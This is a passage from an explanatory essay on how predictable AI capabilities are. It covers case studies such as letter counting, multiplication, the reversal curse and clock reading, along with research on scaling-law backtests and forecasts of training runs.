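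Reasoning before answering lets a model work around its tokeniser, because writing "s, t, r, a, w" turns each letter into a token it can count. Targeted training data probably helped too. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, and presents evidence that developers trained them on it. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on variants, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. The researchers picked these examples from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they don't show how common the errors were.

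For a model that can run code, the problem hardly exists, since a one-line program counts letters exactly.

### Multiplying long numbers

In 2020, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right but only 29% of two-digit multiplications. Addition had improved so abruptly with model size that a forecaster could reasonably have expected multiplication to improve too. Multiplication of short numbers did improve, but long numbers remained difficult.

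The difficulty comes from carrying. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a procedure equivalent to this one, with digits numbered from the right, starting at 0:

$$T_k = q_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} x_i y_j \qquad q_k = \left\lfloor \frac{T_k}{10} \right\rfloor \qquad d_k = T_k - 10\,q_k$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, $T_k$ is the total for column $k$ (its products plus the carry from the column to its right), $q_k$ is the new carry, and $d_k$ is the digit of the answer. For 47 × 86, the steps are:

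| Column | Products | Sum with carry | Digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The product of 47 and 86 is 4,042. A model that answers without writing out its working normally writes the leftmost digit first, but that digit depends on every carry to its right. Changing 86 to 85 gives 3,995, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. The model therefore has to work out all the carries internally before it writes anything.

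When multiplication is worked out in writing, each step needs only a couple of digits and a carry. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) therefore argues that the difficulty lies in how models lay out the calculation, not in multiplication itself. It also notes that standard models fail almost completely on numbers longer than those in their training data, and that adding parameters does not help.

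Experiments on small models fit this account. In the 2025 paper, ordinary training on questions and answers failed to teach a model the links between distant digits. Implicit chain of thought, which trains the model on written steps and then gradually removes them, succeeded. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, and found that separator tokens made the carries learnable. The ability to multiply without written steps therefore depends on the training data and its format, and making a model larger is not enough on its own.

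That paper, from October 2026, still calls long multiplication brittle for frontier models. But it cites work from 2019 and 2025 for this, which is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Reasoning models can write out the steps, which lets them multiply much longer numbers, though not exactly at every length. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products. If a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all of them right only 2% of the time. At 99.99%, it gets them all right 96% of the time. A calculator or a short program gives the exact answer at any practical length, so users with such tools have been able to get exact products for years.

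### Recalling a fact in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that give B and ask for A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (for example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother) 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Famous people make a poor test because the training text mentions them in many ways, so the researchers also trained models on facts about invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes one set of facts that always put the name first, as in a sentence stating that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and another that always put the description first. When the question reversed the order, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

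The cause lies at least partly in the training signal, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). For a text in which A comes before B, the loss is

$$-\ln p(A) - \ln p(B \mid A)$$

Training on text where A comes before B makes the model more likely to produce B after A. Answering the reverse question depends on how likely A is after B. The training objective for this text doesn't include that probability, so nothing in the text pushes the model to learn it. A person who learns who directed a film can usually also name the film when asked about the director.

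Berglund and colleagues found the same failure across model sizes and families. Unlike on the inverse scaling tasks, larger models did no worse than smaller ones, but they still failed. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, March 2024) argued that even training on the entire internet would not fix the problem, because most facts appear rarely and many will always be stated in only one order.

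Their remedy was to train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, while keeping names intact. With the same total compute as a standard model, the resulting model did far better on reversal questions. This changed the training data, not the model's design. Researchers were still working on the problem in April 2026, when *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined training in both directions.

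The failure now matters less in practice because a model can reverse a fact that is in its prompt. A model with a search tool can find the page about the film and read the director's name. Search does not improve the model's recall of facts from training, and a model without search may well still fail on rarely mentioned facts.

### Reading an analogue clock

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock faces. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the median error was three minutes for people and one hour for the best model. Safar did not predict when models would improve. According to The Decoder, he considered it an open question whether scaling up existing methods would be enough.

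The April 2026 figures in the table come from Agarwal (2026), *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, which cites Stanford's AI Index.

| Date | Best model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Late 2025 | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

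Part of the early rise may come from changes to the test, since the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3% in the first row and 18.9% in the second. Even so, models closed roughly two thirds of the gap between their scores and people's in a year.

The short hour hand is one source of error. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels, but often fail when they have to extend its line outward. The hour hand moves 30 degrees an hour, so at 6:50 it is at 205 degrees, only 5 degrees short of the 7. A model that picks the nearest numeral will read 7:50. A small mistake about direction can produce a one-hour error, equal to the best model's median error at launch.

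Longer reasoning did not help at first. On the late 2025 leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. Qwen's ordinary version scored 39.4%, and its thinking version scored 14.4%. A model that misjudges where a clock hand points can reason correctly from there and still give the wrong time.

Targeted data may have helped more. Illingworth points out that anyone can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like, and attributes the progress on ClockBench to the benchmark itself, which gave developers something to improve. This is plausible, but companies rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to separate the effect of targeted data from that of general progress in vision.

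A November 2026 experiment in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what models still lack. The team built a program that draws clocks showing a requested time and had three automatic readers check the results. A reading counted only if both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested position, which is one minute for the minute hand.

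| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| ItsAboutTime, a small dedicated network | 77.7% | 77.6% |

The program drew some clocks wrongly, so no reader could have scored 100%. But the dedicated reader's score didn't fall on times like 3:17, as it should have if the program had drawn those clocks worse. The large models therefore seem to read times like 3:15 much better than times like 3:17. The experiment limited them to short outputs, so they might do better with more room to reason.

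Newer models look much better when precision matters less. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude models report the position of each hand on thousands of generated dials, with a tolerance of five minutes. The models agreed on the category for 96% to 97% of the dials. This doesn't establish that they were accurate, since two models can make the same mistake and a good share of the dials showed the same time. But it does suggest that by October 2026 the best models could roughly read a clean clock face.

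Drawing a clock is a separate skill from reading one. Most image generators default to 10:10, the time usually shown in watch advertisements. Cazzaniga asked 20 current generators for images of three clocks, each set to a different time other than 10:10. All three clocks were right in 34% of the images. Adding a drawn reference dial raised this to 75%, though two of OpenAI's generators did not need it.

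### Judging what is in a picture

Models also differ greatly in how well they can tell which way a symbol on an eye chart points, one of the simplest visual tasks. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four chatbots on identical charts.

| Chatbot | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
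| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

Turning on thinking raised Grok's score by more than 32 points and slightly lowered GPT's. Prompt wording mattered even more. Through its developer interface, Claude scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a shortened one. No one could have judged a forecast that "models" would or would not read an eye chart in 2026 unless it named the model, the mode and the prompt.

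Models have done better on spatial questions posed in words. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. People scored 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in late 2025. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September 2026.

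The best models now seem to do about as well as an ordinary person on this test, but the human figure is too imprecise to show that they have overtaken people. It comes from nine participants who each answered 25 questions, and sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about 5 points either way. The questions are text only and the models had no tools, so reasoning and general progress must have produced most of the improvement.

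In the broadest recent test, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions, some in text and some with images. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four similar questions, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts, 16 answers in all.

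The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got full credit for only 85.8% of question families on average. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got full credit for 92.4% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%. The models could not use code or web search.

People averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. Nobody tested people on whole families. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because real errors cluster on particular questions. Still, the exam does not show that people are more reliable than Astra. DeepMind also chose questions on which a model's failure would be surprising, which makes models look worse than they would on randomly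 chosen everyday questions.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes another example, a question about whether two more books would fit on a library shelf. The shelf had gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was too little space. Elorian selected its examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often models fail.

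### The sceptics' predictions

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, has published more predictions with specific dates than most sceptics, but few of them concern skills as basic as counting letters. In May 2022 he listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including answering questions reliably about a novel and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The list was a reply to Elon Musk, who expected human-level AI by then. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet Musk $500,000 on the disagreement in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

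The prediction about proofs already looks wrong or nearly so. In 2026 AI systems wrote or helped write many complete Lean proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus specified arbitrary proofs from the existing literature, which is a stricter test than checking a model's own results, but three years remain. In early 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance that AI would manage this before 2030, and a 99% chance for the task involving the novel. If Marcus's flat "will not" means 95% confidence, its Brier score would be 0.90 for a task that AI achieves, compared with 0.01 for a forecast that gave AI a 90% chance.

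Marcus did better over a shorter period. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of that year. This probably came true, because several of the tasks require work as good as that of leading humans. He gave no probability, so the prediction can't be given a Brier score.

Those ten tasks are also the subject of a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI could do at least eight by the end of 2027, and that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would give $20,000 if it couldn't. Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is

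$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even, and Brundage needs 91%, so Marcus's acceptance of the bet is weak evidence of how confident he was. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 17% chance for Brundage in January 2025. If AI does fewer than eight tasks, the 91% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.83 and the 17% forecast a score of 0.03. If it does eight or more, the scores would be 0.01 and 0.69. Both forecasts predate the mathematical results of 2026, which would probably raise the 17% today.

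The prediction closest to these skills is that pure language models will still make "stupid errors" in 2029. Traders gave it 50% in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. It was still true in November 2026, when the best model failed some part of nearly one in twelve families on DeepMind's exam. But people fail easy questions too, and the prediction has no threshold for how rare the errors would have to become for Marcus to be wrong. A chatbot that counts letters by running a program also may not qualify as a "pure" language model.

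## How often extrapolation works across many tasks

People mostly write about forecasts that were very accurate or very wrong, so individual cases may give a skewed picture. Studies that test extrapolation on many tasks are less prone to this bias.

Almost all of these studies are backtests, so hindsight may have made extrapolation look more accurate than it would have been in advance. A backtest where extrapolation fails is somewhat stronger evidence than one where it works, although a researcher who wants to show failure can choose a strict criterion. Only one study below, on small models, includes forecasts registered before the outcomes existed.

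### Averages and single tasks

Suppose a forecaster predicts a model's scores on 25 tasks and is typically off by 18 points on each. If the errors are independent, those that are too high largely cancel those that are too low. The typical error of the average score is then

$$\frac{18}{\sqrt{25}} = 3.6$$

or about 4 points. But if all 25 forecasts are 18 points too low for the same reason, the average is also 18 points too low. Most real cases are somewhere in between. If the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the average over $n$ tasks is

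$$18\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average, 25 tasks | Error of the average, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 6.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 0.25 | 9.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 1 | 18 points | 18 points |

Even a modest correlation between forecast errors on different tasks removes most of the benefit of averaging over more tasks. A forecaster who did not foresee reasoning models in mid-2024 would have predicted scores that were too low on many mathematics and science benchmarks, so averaging across them would not have helped much.

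Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, compared the two kinds of forecast. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. For each dataset, they fitted curves to six small models and used the curves to predict the largest model's average error rate across 17 tasks. Training the six small models took about a twentieth of the compute used to train the largest.

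The table gives prediction errors relative to the true share of wrong answers. If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, a 10% error means the prediction was off by 4 percentage points.

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

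The averages were far more predictable than the single tasks, but the two smallest errors were probably partly luck. If the four tasks shown are typical and their errors are independent, averaging 17 such tasks would leave errors of roughly 3% to 9%. The RedPajama result also depended heavily on the largest of the six models. Without it, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because leaving that model out means extrapolating to about 280 times the compute of the largest fitted model instead of about 24 times.

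Gadre and colleagues had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance. This filter is reasonable for a developer, but it removes many of the tasks that are hardest to forecast.

### How many tasks follow a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly as loss fell, along a curve that a simple transformation turns into a straight line. On the other 28, scores fell, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

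The 39% figure measures how well a curve fits existing results, without extrapolation, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. It may also be too low for frontier developers, because their small runs are often larger than these models and so do better than chance on more tasks.

But a curve can fit well and still extrapolate badly. Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) predicts accuracy from training compute with an S-curve. Patel and colleagues used this method as one of the baselines in their backtest on OLMo-3-7B, which extrapolated over 18 times the compute. The S-curve came within 5 points on five of the ten benchmarks. It missed CommonsenseQA by 13 points and HellaSwag by more than 10, even though it had explained over 90% of the variation in the HellaSwag results it was fitted to.

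Lourie and colleagues also showed that a trend can depend on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the ending of a story, models trained on C4, a dataset of ordinary web text, follow the same curve as models trained on RedPajama when researchers measure loss on C4. When they measure loss on computer code, the C4 models appear much better at any given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so training on it lowers the loss on code without improving performance on HellaSwag. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reverses which dataset looks better.

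Whether scores follow a predictable trend also depends on the details of the test. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another group's experiments, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in the first set of experiments but followed a smooth curve in the second. One known difference is that the first group offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed a trend only in the first set, but this is weaker evidence because the second set's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

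Some of this instability goes away if the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the record of scaling laws for benchmark scores mixed, but cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability when the data is fixed, even if the model's size, architecture or tokeniser changes. This helps a developer with a fixed dataset more than an outsider comparing different companies' models.

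### Filling gaps and predicting larger models

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used a much larger set of results from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks contributed by many researchers. They gathered 56,143 scores from 51 models in six families on 313 subtasks. They then trained programs to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

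The table shows the typical error (root mean square) when they withheld different parts of the data.

| Withheld results | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 5 points |
| All scores for some pairs of model family and task | 7 points |
| All scores for a group of families on a group of tasks | 8 points |
| All scores for the largest GPT-3 model | 13 points |
| All scores for the largest PaLM model | 27 points |

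In the first three rows, the program mostly fills gaps between known results. Given a model's score with one solved example and with three, it can easily estimate the score with two. Skills that jump abruptly with scale can look predictable for the same reason. One such skill, a modified arithmetic task, was among the five most predictable tasks, presumably because the program had been given similar results that included the jump.

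Only the last two rows resemble a forecast of a bigger model, and the errors there are much larger. The second-largest PaLM model had about a ninth of the largest one's parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, so the largest used less than ten times as much compute. Yet the predictions explained only 15% of the variation in the largest model's scores. Guessing that model's average score for every task would have been almost as accurate. Ye and colleagues call the extrapolation results preliminary, and two held-out models are too few to estimate a typical error. But the difference in error is a good reason to distrust claims of predictability based on randomly withheld scores.

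*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a method for predicting a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. When half of a model's known scores were hidden, the median error in predicting them was below 15% of the true score on 35 of 49 benchmarks. The method could save a developer many tests of a finished model, but it requires some of that model's scores, so it cannot predict what an untrained model will do.

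*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is a backtest on about 100 public models. It describes each model by a few underlying abilities and lets model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Ruan and colleagues report that they could precisely predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks. The same limit applies to this result, because a forecaster using the method before training would first have to predict those scores. The paper also reports that several skills that seem to emerge abruptly follow a smooth S-curve that can be predicted from small models. This disagrees with the more pessimistic results above, perhaps partly because of the choice of tasks.

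### Which relations to compute lasted

A curve can also go out of date as training methods improve. In Zhang and colleagues' study of open models, this happened to the curve marking the cutoff for the top 2% of scores on the hardest MATH problems.

The boundary was stable for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. It moved somewhat on IFEval, a test of following instructions. When the researchers added about 2,400 models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries mostly held, again with MATH as the main exception.

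These tests extrapolate in time but not in compute, because they include only newer models within the range of compute already covered. A constant boundary that ignored compute also did fairly well. Over all six benchmarks, the share of newer models under it differed from the intended 98% by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for the boundary that used compute. A boundary also shows only what the best-tuned models trained with a given amount of compute can reach, which is much less specific than the score of the next model.

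A separate fit holds the number of parameters fixed instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest models, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the rise comes from extra compute, because newer models of the same size usually train on more text. Even so, a forecast from size alone would have failed badly on both benchmarks.

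### A blind test of when a skill appears

The study with the strongest design used much smaller models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when a model would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. For example, a model that has read "A B" and later reads "A" again should predict "B".

Howe trained 30 tiny models with identical settings but different random starting values. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Each model first developed a component that attends to the previous token, and induction builds on this component. The component passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before induction appeared. Training loss ranked the models equally well, but it gave only about 50 steps of warning, when induction was already emerging.

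Howe then settled on a rule that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the threshold, and tested it unchanged on new runs. The skill appeared within that interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The interval is only 300 steps wide, while the original models acquired the skill at points spread over 1,750 steps, so the rule did much better than predicting the same step for every model.

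The rule failed in two further experiments that Howe designed to attack it. In one language, attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs that had no way to learn induction. Requiring an early sign of copying as well removed these false alarms. In the other experiment, halving the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text per training step) more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio:

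$$t_{\text{skill}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Under the new rule, an alarm at step 5,000 means the skill should appear at about step 5,950. The rule's interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. In a blind test at another learning rate, the skill appeared within that interval in all 5 runs.

The result fell within the forecast interval in 24 of 25 blind forecasts, which is impressive even though each forecast looked only slightly ahead. Howe kept the registrations in a public code repository, not with a third party. The larger limitation is that the forecasts covered only one skill, which has a known precursor. The component also appeared before the skill in public models from the Pythia and OLMo families, but those have only one run per setting, so nobody can test the timing rule on them. For most abilities that matter in frontier models, researchers don't know what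 to watch for, and a developer doesn't have 30 identical runs on which to calibrate an interval.

### Language models as forecasters of training runs

In November, Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, 2026) tested whether language models can forecast how a training run will go. They collected 682 real runs and showed each forecaster the first 20% of each run's curve, along with the settings, a description and some of the code. The forecaster then predicted eight later points, up to the end of the run.

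They compared every forecast with simply repeating the last value seen:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of repeating the last value}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as repetition scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. If repetition is off by 0.10, a forecast with a score of 0.70 is off by 0.03.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best method using only the curve |
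|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Repeating the last value is easy to beat on pretraining loss, because the loss predictably keeps falling. A program that only extends the curve does almost as well there as the best language model. Rewards in reinforcement learning are noisy, so repeating the last value is much harder to beat, just as simple rules were for human forecasters on slow-moving questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models on fine-tuning, scored -0.15 on reinforcement learning. The publicly shared runs were hard to predict mainly because their logs recorded few points.

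This is also a backtest, and a language model could have seen some of the public logs in training. Zhao and colleagues fixed the main test sets before evaluating any model, so they couldn't pick favorable runs afterwards.

The language models' clearest advantage was using information that the curve did not contain. In one experiment, the researchers trained 36 pairs of small models. In each pair, they changed the code for one model so that part of it stopped learning after the first 20% of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

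No method reliably predicted failure. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method identified 41% of failing runs in advance.

Language models forecast the results of AI research agents poorly for single runs but better for groups of runs. An agent's best score so far often stays flat for a long time and then jumps, and the models tended to predict gains that did not happen. On single runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored -0.11 and Claude Opus 5 scored -0.05, both slightly worse than repeating the last value. When given the first 20% of several runs on the same task and asked to predict the median final result, they scored 0.33 and 0.34. A simple statistical method also scored 0.33, so the improvement came from pooling the runs and not from the models' knowledge of research.
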